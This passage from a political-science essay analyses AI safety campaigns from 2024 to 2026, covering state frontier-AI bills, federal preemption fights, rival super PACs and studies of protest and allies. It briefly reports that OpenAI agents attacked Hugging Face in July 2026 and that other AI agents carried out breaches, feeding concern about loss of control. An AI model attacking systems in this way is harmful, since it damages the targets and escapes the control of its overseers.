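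Kolb's explanation is that a government with no reactors has spent little, so it loses little by giving way. A government that has already built an industry will defend it, so campaigners have to obstruct the programme, which requires access points. This is plausible, though 14 countries are very few and several of his variables were correlated. In both samples, conflict among political elites had the strongest correlation with success, and the strength of the movement had no significant correlation with it.

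Kriesi's theory helps explain why access points are useful mainly for obstruction. He distinguishes between preventing a new disadvantage and winning a new policy. Fragmented states often let challengers veto a proposal, but they also struggle to adopt and carry out reforms. He expects new policies to be very hard to win in any kind of state.

Delay helped anti-nuclear campaigners because a reactor needed a licence. AI campaigners don't have this advantage, because no American law requires a licence to train a frontier model, so training continues while legislators argue. A developer can also defeat a safety bill by blocking it at any one stage of the legislative process.

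### Four state bills

American state legislatures are among the lawmaking bodies most open to outsiders. In California, an advocacy group can sponsor a bill by helping to write it, finding a legislator to introduce it and organising support. Four bills from three states show how much this access helped campaigners.

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the state's chamber of commerce opposed it.

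Supporters and opponents of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, could testify in committee. But the bill was weakened most in August 2024, when the Assembly's appropriations committee decided which costly bills to advance, a stage at which it takes no testimony. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted several changes that Anthropic had requested. He replaced a proposed new agency with a nine-member board and removed the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

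**California's SB 53.** On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts, including Stanford's Fei-Fei Li, would help the state develop "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and took public comments, which let outsiders contribute to the governor's side of the process, as they could not in 2024. Wiener built SB 53 around the group's recommendations, and Encode and Economic Security California Action were again among the sponsors. A July version required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

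Encode also campaigned for New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. New York governors can demand amendments before signing a bill, and this stage has no hearings. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments for the rest of the year, while more than 150 parents wrote to ask her to sign the bill unchanged and industry groups lobbied against it. She signed in December, after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with language close to that of SB 53. The changes removed the ban on unsafe releases and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

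*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Secure AI helped shape Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI's representative told a Senate committee in April 2026 that Illinois, California and New York could together create a de facto national direction. In May the trade group TechNet objected to the bill's yearly audits, arguing that there were no national standards for auditors to apply. The audits stayed in the bill, which only five senators and no House members voted against. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July.

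The four texts differ most in what they would make a developer do besides publish information:

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to take care to prevent a catastrophe | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
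| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | Share of training cost | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the amended RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Illinois's law starts on the same day, with audits from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). (Dougherty gives 2028 as the start date for the whole law, which is probably a confusion with the audits.)

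The audit requirement is the clearest case of campaigners recovering something they had lost. It was in SB 1047, was dropped from SB 53, and became law in Illinois. New York's role is less clear. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the state initially passed a similar requirement. Dougherty reports that New York's law required a single audit when a developer became large enough, but Latham & Watkins find no counterpart to the Illinois rule in either SB 53 or New York's law.

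Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, told Dougherty that an auditor would check only whether a developer had followed its own framework. A company could write an undemanding framework, follow it perfectly and still release a dangerous model. None of the three laws stops or slows training.

### Was the veto a failure?

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. Wiener replied that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

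It is hard to accept Newsom's objection about size as decisive, because he later signed SB 53, which also applies only to models above a very high computing threshold and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If anything, SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047. The biggest change was the lighter burden on developers, who no longer faced a duty of care or a shutdown requirement. SB 53 also drew on an expert report and met less industry opposition, so the burden may not have been the only thing that mattered to him.

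There is good evidence that the veto led to the later law. In his veto message, Newsom accepted that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that California might have to act alone if Congress didn't. The expert group he announced that day supplied the basis for SB 53. Amenta and colleagues look for this kind of evidence in the record of a decision, and by their standard this is one of the better-documented cases in AI.

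*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024) committed the bill's supporters to further work on legislation. Losing campaigns usually say that, so it is weaker evidence than their opponents' expectation of new rules. When CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom for the veto, it said that work on new standards would continue the following year.

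The veto of SB 1047 was a defeat for the demand that developers answer for unsafe conduct, but a step towards making them disclose what they do. By the end of 2026 campaigners had won disclosure laws in three states, but no state had met their demand on unsafe conduct. They might have won a disclosure law in 2024 if they had asked for nothing more. But SB 53, California's later disclosure law, may have looked moderate only because SB 1047 had come first. The public record isn't enough to tell which is right.

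Illinois's near-unanimous vote for SB 315 is weaker evidence of campaigners' strength than it appears. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. Developers already had to comply with California's, so most of the Illinois law required little extra of them. The main exception was the audit requirement, which was the part TechNet fought.

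### Washington, Brussels, London and Beijing

The US Congress has more access points than a state legislature and has produced much less. The Sanders bill and ControlAI's draft show that campaigners can get a hearing there. But at the Illinois signing, Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass even a law like his, and by December 2026 they still hadn't passed one. A federal bill has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and it usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate.

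The federal executive is harder for outsiders to influence. One executive order set up a voluntary regime for frontier models and let the director of the National Security Agency decide how much computing power a model must use to be covered, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. An intelligence agency doesn't hold public hearings on such questions. People who want stricter rules have had little influence even when the White House has consulted the public. It received more than 10,000 comments on its 2025 AI Action Plan, which then made removing regulation one of its main aims.

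In the European Union, outsiders had several chances to shape the AI Act, a binding law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute pressed for some, and the European Parliament added them in 2023. France, Germany and Italy then tried to replace these rules with self-regulation, but the rules survived in reduced form. The institute's campaigning was not the only reason they were added, since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had made the gap obvious.

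Almost 1,000 participants, including civil society groups, then contributed to a code of practice that explains how developers can comply. Developers had separate workshops with the drafters. Signing was voluntary, and Meta refused. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but left the main duties on frontier developers in place. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that break those duties. This makes the EU's law stronger than any of the American state laws, although, like them, it doesn't limit training.

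Britain is a centralised state where a government with a majority can usually pass the laws it wants. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for such rules by December 2025, but the government had not introduced a bill. Bills from individual MPs, such as Sobel's on superintelligence, rarely become law unless ministers give them parliamentary time. Campaigners therefore have plenty of access to legislators but little to the ministers who decide. If ministers changed their minds, though, a law could pass much faster than in Washington.

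China is far more closed to independent campaigners than any of Kitschelt's four cases. Organisations need official approval to register, and the authorities can treat unapproved protest as a threat to public order, so a group like PauseAI could not operate there openly. The state still takes advice from academics and companies. When its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and invited comments, they asked for looser rules. The final version that July exempted systems that developers don't offer to the public, and replaced a duty to guarantee that training data was accurate with a duty to take steps to improve its accuracy. China regulates AI services more tightly than the United States in several respects, but the government's own priorities explain this better than outside pressure does. In late 2026 the government was no more willing than Washington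 to slow development.

### When more access points help

When a decision must pass every one of several stages, each stage gives opponents another chance to stop it. Access points of this kind help campaigners who want to block something and hinder those who want to get something passed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a safety bill must pass five stages and that industry has a 20% chance of stopping it at each. The bill becomes law about 33% of the time, so its campaigners lose about two-thirds of their fights. Now suppose that a reactor needs five permits and that campaigners have a 20% chance of blocking each one. This system is as open as the first, but campaigners win about two-thirds of the time because the reactor goes ahead only about 33% of the time.

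This probably explains much of the difference between the anti-nuclear results and the AI ones. It also suggests that AI campaigners will find openness more useful when a company needs permission for something, such as building a data centre.

Federalism also helps campaigners, because a bill that fails in one state can pass in another. If three states each had an independent 33% chance of passing it, the chance that at least one passes it would be about 70%. One state may be nearly enough because, as Crowell & Moring point out, the three state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world.

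Campaigners' chances in different legislatures are not independent, because the same companies lobby in every capital and legislators copy one another. Copying helped the later bills to pass but also drew them towards a text that developers had already accepted. Success can also close access points. Illinois's law prevents local governments from regulating AI themselves, which Davis Wright Tremaine list among the law's distinctive features. Congress could preempt state regulation in the same way, and campaigners would then have to win in Washington, where they have so far won least.

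## Divisions among political and business elites

From mid-2025 to the end of 2026, the White House, Republican leaders in Congress and several of the largest AI companies repeatedly tried to preempt state AI laws, but Congress never passed the law they wanted. Campaigners fought each attempt, as did Republican governors and conservative senators, and Anthropic opposed the first one. Preemption is therefore the best AI case for examining elite division, the factor that correlated most strongly with success in Kolb's study of anti-nuclear movements.

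### Why division helps outsiders

Politicians and companies can settle a question among themselves when they agree, but once they split, each faction needs more support and becomes willing to deal with groups it would normally ignore. Factions also have reasons to leak. A draft of President Trump's executive order against state AI laws leaked in November 2025, and Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025) reports that the leak set off opposition across the political spectrum weeks before he signed the order.

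A faction that can't pass its own policies can often still block its rivals' policies, which mostly benefits whoever prefers the status quo. A divided Congress did not override state AI laws, but it also passed no federal safety law.

Division among elites helps campaigners only if one faction wants something close to what the campaigners want. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about regulation, but both train frontier models, so their dispute is more useful to a group seeking audits than to one seeking a halt.

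The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers a related explanation of when business loses. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied fights over corporate control, such as the rules on hostile takeovers, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters follow such rules. Managers understand them far better than legislators do, politicians defer to that expertise, and lobbyists can negotiate the details in private, so managers usually got what they wanted, whichever party governed. He argues that managers lose this advantage when an issue becomes salient, meaning that ordinary voters care about it. Politicians who side with business then risk losing votes, and their rivals can gain by attacking them.

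If he is right, companies should try to keep AI policy obscure and campaigners should try to draw public attention to it. The private negotiations that weakened New York's RAISE Act fit this pattern, and so does the industry's approach in Washington, where its allies twice tried to put preemption into a much larger bill.

### The fight over preemption

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas suggested a moratorium on state AI laws at a hearing in May 2025. Inside Privacy recounts that the House then passed a ten-year version as part of the president's budget bill. Senate rules keep most non-budget policy out of such bills, so Cruz made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money. This gave campaigners an argument that had little to do with AI. According to Axios (2025), they warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, not just of the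 $500 million meant for AI.

Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. So did organisations ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee Democrats' statement *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the loudest Republican critic, agreed with Cruz on a compromise five-year moratorium that exempted some laws protecting children and musicians. Campaigners argued that a loophole would still endanger Tennessee's protections. Blackburn then backed out and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in seeking to remove the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

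The margin makes the result look far more secure than it was. Cruz offered to accept the amendment by voice vote, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one, according to a second Axios (2025) report. By then a senator had nothing to gain from defending the moratorium in public, and Cruz voted to remove it. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes his view that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. Republicans held 53 seats, so if Democrats stayed united, four Republican defectors were enough to remove the moratorium.

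The evidence that campaigners affected the outcome is fairly good. Blackburn changed her mind after they attacked the compromise, citing "problems with the language", and Cruz blamed "outside interests". But she had opposed the moratorium before the compromise, Nashville's music industry had a stake in Tennessee's law, and most governors in her party were on her side. Campaigners probably persuaded a senator who already leaned their way, and they could not have done this if Republicans had been united.

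The vote fits Culpepper's account of tactics better than his account of causes. Campaigners did publicize an obscure clause, and a recorded vote forced every senator to take a public position. But there is little sign that ordinary voters were following the clause, and much of the publicity came from state officials who stood to lose power and money.

The next attempt to block state AI laws failed at an earlier stage. In November 2025 Trump urged Congress to act and suggested using the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all favoured a federal standard that would override state rules. Lawmakers on the defence committees resisted, and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said on 2 December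 that the bill wasn't the best place for it. MacKenzie, who works for one of the groups involved, writes in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* that a coalition of parents, unions, faith leaders and state lawmakers had campaigned against the measure. But the committees had their own reasons to keep a contentious provision out of their bill.

Trump signed his executive order on 11 December. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and deny those states some broadband funds. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out that an executive order can't repeal a state law, but Adam Billen of Encode predicted that this one would still frighten states.

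He was partly right. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) finds that the threat to broadband money led Virginia's legislators to hold back, even though the Commerce Department missed its deadline for naming any onerous laws. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. His bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, while the Justice Department and Musk's xAI were suing over Colorado's AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one. But the number of state AI bills kept rising, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that a tech trade group had asked him to veto. Fiefia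 later unseated a sitting Republican senator in a primary, with 69.5% of the vote.

In Congress, supporters of preemption began to offer something in return. Blackburn moved from blocking preemption to negotiating its terms in March 2026, when she released a bill that combined it with protections for children and creators. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans and undergo outside audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These requirements went beyond those of any state.

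Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the AFL-CIO (the largest US union federation), the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation (an AI safety group) still opposed the freeze. A commission of House Democrats on AI refused to support the draft and said that many of the organisations it had consulted felt the same way. Scalise preferred to work through a different Republican. On 23 July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding requirements on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

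On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive and the federal law would override weaker ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. At the start of December 2026, no federal statute preempted state AI laws. Keith (2026) describes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* a panel at which Fiefia and a privacy campaigner both doubted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year. A president who wants light regulation would have to sign any bill.

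| Camp | Favoured overriding state laws | Opposed it, or wanted much stricter federal rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Trump, his adviser David Sacks, Cruz, Scalise | Senator Josh Hawley, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, DeSantis, most governors |
| Democrats | Trahan, in her June draft | Representatives Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer |
| AI companies and investors | OpenAI, Meta, Google, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic, on the 2025 moratorium |

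Republicans disagreed about whether the federal government should preempt (override) state AI laws at all. Some welcomed support from technology billionaires, while others distrusted them or wanted to preserve state laws protecting children. Democrats mostly agreed that AI needed more regulation but argued about what concessions to make in return for a federal law. Campaigners trying to block preemption therefore gained more from the Republican split, but the Democratic split will matter more in 2027 to those who want a federal law.

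### Leading the Future against Public First

The companies' disagreement reached elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums but can't coordinate their spending with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light national rules. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Former members of Congress from both parties run Public First, which supports stricter rules and defends state laws. Scripps News found in federal records that Leading the Future had raised $125 million and that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

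Their biggest contest was the Democratic primary of 23 June 2026 in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator and the RAISE Act's lead sponsor, was the only candidate Leading the Future opposed. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that the group spent more than $8 million against him, while committees favouring AI safety spent more than $19 million for him. With most votes counted, Micah Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%.

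It's hard to tell how much any of this money mattered. Lasher had the endorsements of the governor and the retiring congressman, and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores's chances on a prediction market rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote, so the attacks may have helped him by making him famous. The committees' own polls were too far apart to help. In March, Public First's poll had Bores first with 20%, while Leading the Future's had him third with 11%, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

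Bores's defeat did little harm to his supporters' policy goals, because Lasher had also backed the RAISE Act. "We win either way," Public First's Brad Carson told the Associated Press before the vote. But Leading the Future seems to have wanted mainly to frighten other politicians. Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee, which spent more than $40 million in 2024 opposing Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost.

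There is little evidence that the warning worked. Members of Congress proposed stricter AI bills after June than before, including the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and that the committee's only named Democratic donor also withdrew. Brown won a Senate seat in November after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres. But some legislators may have decided not to propose a bill, and no public record would show this.

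### What the November results can show

In November 2026, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates (85%) won, with two races still uncalled. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates (59%) won. Public First had spent over $63 million, compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future.

These rates are weak evidence of influence because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 of the 48 had a 95% chance of winning without help and the other eight had a 40% chance. About 41 would win even if the committee's money had no effect.

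A group with a lower win rate may still have helped its candidates. If Public First's 17 candidates each had a 45% chance of winning without its help, they would win between seven and eight seats on average, so ten wins would mean a gain of two or three. But luck alone would produce ten or more wins about 18% of the time, and probably more often in a year when a national swing affected many races at once.

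Safe seats can still be worth contesting, because the primary there usually decides who goes to Congress. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks spent heavily in primaries, then largely withdrew from general elections. Public First put more than $1.6 million into Foushee's primary in North Carolina, which she won. Judging either committee requires knowing how such primaries would have gone without it, which a count of November winners can't show.

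A winning candidate may also ignore the donor. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulation that the group's funders opposed. Backing likely winners can still make sense for a group that mostly wants to block laws, because such a group needs only enough access to delay or weaken a bill.

### Incidents and the national swing

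Two events in 2026 might each have influenced politicians more than any civil society campaign did. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which made loss of control over AI a news story. A national swing also gave Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats.

Incidents in the summer of 2026 can't explain the earlier defeats. The moratorium fell a year before the attack, the defence bill attempt failed seven months before it, and unions and civil liberties groups had rejected the Obernolte–Trahan draft by early June.

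Recent incidents made Congress more willing to act, but some of the text it was considering came from earlier campaigns. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) connects the new interest in cybersecurity bills with recent breaches by AI agents. One bill, from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would let victims sue over hacking by such agents. In September, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, Democrats were loudly demanding regulation in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Yet the June draft already contained safety plans and audits. An analyst quoted in The New Republic's *This Could Be the Biggest Issue of 2027* says the FRONTIER Act drew on the California and New York laws, both of which Encode had campaigned for.

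Trahan's move to floor preemption probably had several causes too. Pressure from unions and civil liberties groups helps explain what she changed, since the move addressed the main objection they had raised in June. The election helps explain the timing, because with a Democratic majority she no longer needed Obernolte to get a bill through the House. Political mediation theory predicts this kind of combination, but one case is weak support for it.

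Concern about AI may partly explain Democrats' gains. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

Exit polls are reasonable evidence of what voters thought, but they can't show how the same people would have voted if AI had not been an issue. A lifelong Democrat could truthfully call AI a major factor without having considered voting for anyone else. The 56% figure also combines AI with data centres, so it counts voters angry about electricity bills together with those who fear superintelligence. The figure is not evidence that most voters want a pause on frontier training. Following the same voters through the year, or comparing similar districts where candidates did and didn't campaign on AI, would give a better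 estimate of how many votes the issue changed.

The polls can still influence Congress because politicians avoid what they believe voters will punish. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective said in a syndicated story on NDTV Profit that members would fear being on the wrong side of voters more than the industry's spending. This is Culpepper's mechanism, and the evidence for it is much better in late 2026 than it was when the moratorium fell.

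### When one developer funds the opposition to another

Public First's opponents say it is a vehicle for Anthropic. Rival candidates in the New York primary called Bores a pawn in a corporate fight, according to Associated Press' *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026). Carson replied that his side had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic gave $20 million. By those figures, Anthropic had supplied 40% of the money, and by September it had supplied half of Public First Action's funds. According to a Transformer headline, Anthropic's donations could not be used to influence elections. However, a restricted gift can still pay for other work, which frees unrestricted money for campaigning.

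Anthropic has commercial reasons to support some rules. It endorsed SB 53, and a similar national law would bind its competitors to practices it says it already follows. Mixed motives don't make the rules bad or stop an ally from helping campaigners win, but they do make Public First's successes weaker evidence of what outsiders can achieve alone.

The committees kept supporting Bores after he proposed in April to tax AI use and equity in frontier developers to compensate displaced workers. The proposal would have cost Anthropic money, so their support is some evidence against the charge that Anthropic was buying obedience. The coalition against preemption has a stronger claim to independence. It beat the moratorium before Public First existed, and its unions, governors and parents' groups had their own reasons to oppose the measure. Anthropic was one ally among many, and the others would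 probably have fought without it.

Public First's stated aims are public safeguards and freedom for states to legislate, both of which Anthropic can accept while it continues to build larger models. But a campaign to stop frontier training that came to depend on Anthropic's money would find it hard to demand that the company stop.

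## Support from scientists, legislators and other powerful allies

Scientists, legislators, former employees and religious leaders offer campaigns help other than money. AI campaigns have had far more of some kinds of help than of others.

### What each kind of ally supplies

Scientists mainly give campaigns credibility. Almost nobody can check whether a future AI system might escape human control, so people judge the warning largely by who gives it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the research behind today's models, which makes them hard to dismiss. They have less authority on questions outside their field, such as whether China would keep to a treaty.

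Legislators have formal power. They can question ministers, propose amendments and vote, although one backbencher's share of that power is small.

Former employees bring inside knowledge to campaigns. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Jacob Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, also attended. Coxon wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, and he named Anthropic as one of the few organisations that might achieve such self-improvement by 2027. He had worked at Anthropic until September, which gave him inside knowledge that outsiders making the same forecast lack. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly because the field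 changes every few months.

Religious leaders offer moral authority. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to AI and human dignity. The encyclical brought the subject to many people who would not read an AI safety group's website, but it doesn't oblige any government to act. Donors pay for staff and research, and they fund election advertising through committees like Public First.

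### Do protest and allies work only together?

The sociologist Marco Giugni ran some of the most direct tests of whether campaigners need outside support. *Useless Protest?* (Giugni, 2007) followed the American ecology, anti-nuclear and peace movements from 1975 to 1995 and compared three possibilities. Protest might change policy directly, it might do so indirectly by first winning over politicians or the public, or it might do so only when allies or favourable public opinion are present at the same time.

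He counted protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the *New York Times*. He measured support from allies by the Democratic share of seats in Congress and by how often politicians and officials publicly took the movement's side. He took public opinion from long-running polls. His policy measures were environmental spending, nuclear power's share of electricity, permits for new reactors and the military's share of the federal budget. He checked whether protest, allied support and public opinion in each year predicted the change in policy a year later.

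Protest alone never predicted a change in the direction that campaigners wanted. Military spending even tended to rise after years with many peace protests. The two-step route failed as well. Some combinations did better:

- Federal environmental spending rose after years that combined protest, supportive statements and favourable opinion. The coefficient was 0.66, where 0 means no relationship and 1 is roughly a perfect one.
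- Nuclear power's share of electricity fell after years that combined protest with public opposition to new plants (−0.49). Adding allies made no difference.
- The peace movement gained nothing from any combination.

Election spending by the movements' own political committees had no measurable effect on policy, alone or in combination.

Giugni calls the joint effect moderate at best, and even that may overstate it. Of his 25 joint tests, five passed a lenient threshold in the hoped-for direction, when chance alone would produce about one. Each test used 16 to 20 yearly observations and no control variables. More seriously, he multiplied protest by the other factors without also including each factor separately, so the product can look important when only one factor is. For federal environmental spending, the coefficient was 0.02 for protest alone, 0.37 for supportive statements alone and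 0.48 for the two multiplied. Politicians' statements could account for most of the 0.48. The study is therefore better evidence that protest alone isn't enough than that protest adds much once allies are in place.

Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, retested the idea on 30 periods of unusually high or low protest in the United States, Italy and Switzerland. They used qualitative comparative analysis, the method that Amenta applied to the Townsend Plan, and again found that protest was never sufficient alone. Their data give these counts:

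| Movement | Policy changed after high protest | Policy changed after low protest |
|---|---|---|
| Ecology | 3 of 4 periods | 0 of 5 periods |
| Anti-nuclear | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Peace | 1 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| All three | 5 of 14 | 6 of 16 |

Overall, policy changed about as often when the movements were quiet as when they were active. Protest may well have helped the ecology movement, whose demands threatened the state least. A treaty to pause frontier AI looks more like the peace movement's demands, since it involves military power and needs a rival country's agreement.

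The retest is weaker evidence about allies than it seems. Giugni and Yamasaki count American environmental policy in 1987–90 as a success without allies in Congress, even though Democrats held 59% of the seats, because their cut-off fell between 59% and the higher shares of the 1970s. They also moved the cut-off between the two halves of their analysis, so Italy's ecology movement of 1984–88 lacks allies in one half and has them in the other.

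A reviewer of *Social Protest and Policy Change*, Giugni's 2004 book on the same movements, points out that whatever provokes a movement also pushes politicians and the public towards change, which makes the movement's own effect hard to judge. The Hugging Face attack creates the same problem for judging AI campaigns.

### Four public statements

AI campaigners have most often used prominent supporters to sign public statements. Four stand out:

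| Statement and organiser | Demand | Some of the signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, Future of Life Institute | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk | Worldwide coverage, but no leading developer paused |
| May 2023, Center for AI Safety | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Campaigners still use it to recruit legislators |
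| October 2025, Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen | British and American bills in 2026, but no law |
| November 2026, Center for AI Safety | None of government; it calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" | Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker, Max Tegmark | Anthropic's shares began trading the next day |

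The company heads signed the one-sentence statement about global priorities, which required nothing of them. They could share Hinton's concern and continue training, whereas the pause proposed in the March letter would have stopped their work for half a year. Even signing the March letter did not reliably show how a signatory would act. Musk signed it and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

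The statements did more for public attention. In the week after the March letter, a YouGov poll found that 58–61% of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording, and a later replication by the research group Rethink Priorities found 51%. The demand was popular once people heard it, but the polls don't show that the letter changed their minds, because nobody had asked the same question beforehand.

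The October 2025 statement is the most likely to have influenced lawmakers, since the bills of September 2026 also sought to prohibit superintelligence. Miotti cites its signatories as proof of momentum towards a ban. But the bills came after the Hugging Face attack, and ControlAI had been promoting a ban to legislators for months, so it is unclear how much the statement contributed.

None of the first three has a documented effect on what a developer trained. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slower pace in September 2026, days after one employee resigned, rather than after a petition.

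The November 2026 statement took a different approach by naming one company, Anthropic, which it accused of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. Its organisers cited the company's decision that February to drop its promise to pause alone if necessary. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They could support the criticism without agreeing on what Anthropic should do instead. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17, but many things affect a new share price. It is also too early to look for changes in the company's research.

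### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI has tried to use the credibility of such allies to win support from British politicians. Its *Campaign Statement* for them opens by citing the Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives who said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It then says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised.

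ControlAI's campaign began in December 2024 with about three staff and no parliamentary contacts. By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators supported it, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by the pseudonymous lgonza. Ninety-three sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures. About half of the politicians ControlAI briefed who weren't already supporters went on to sign.

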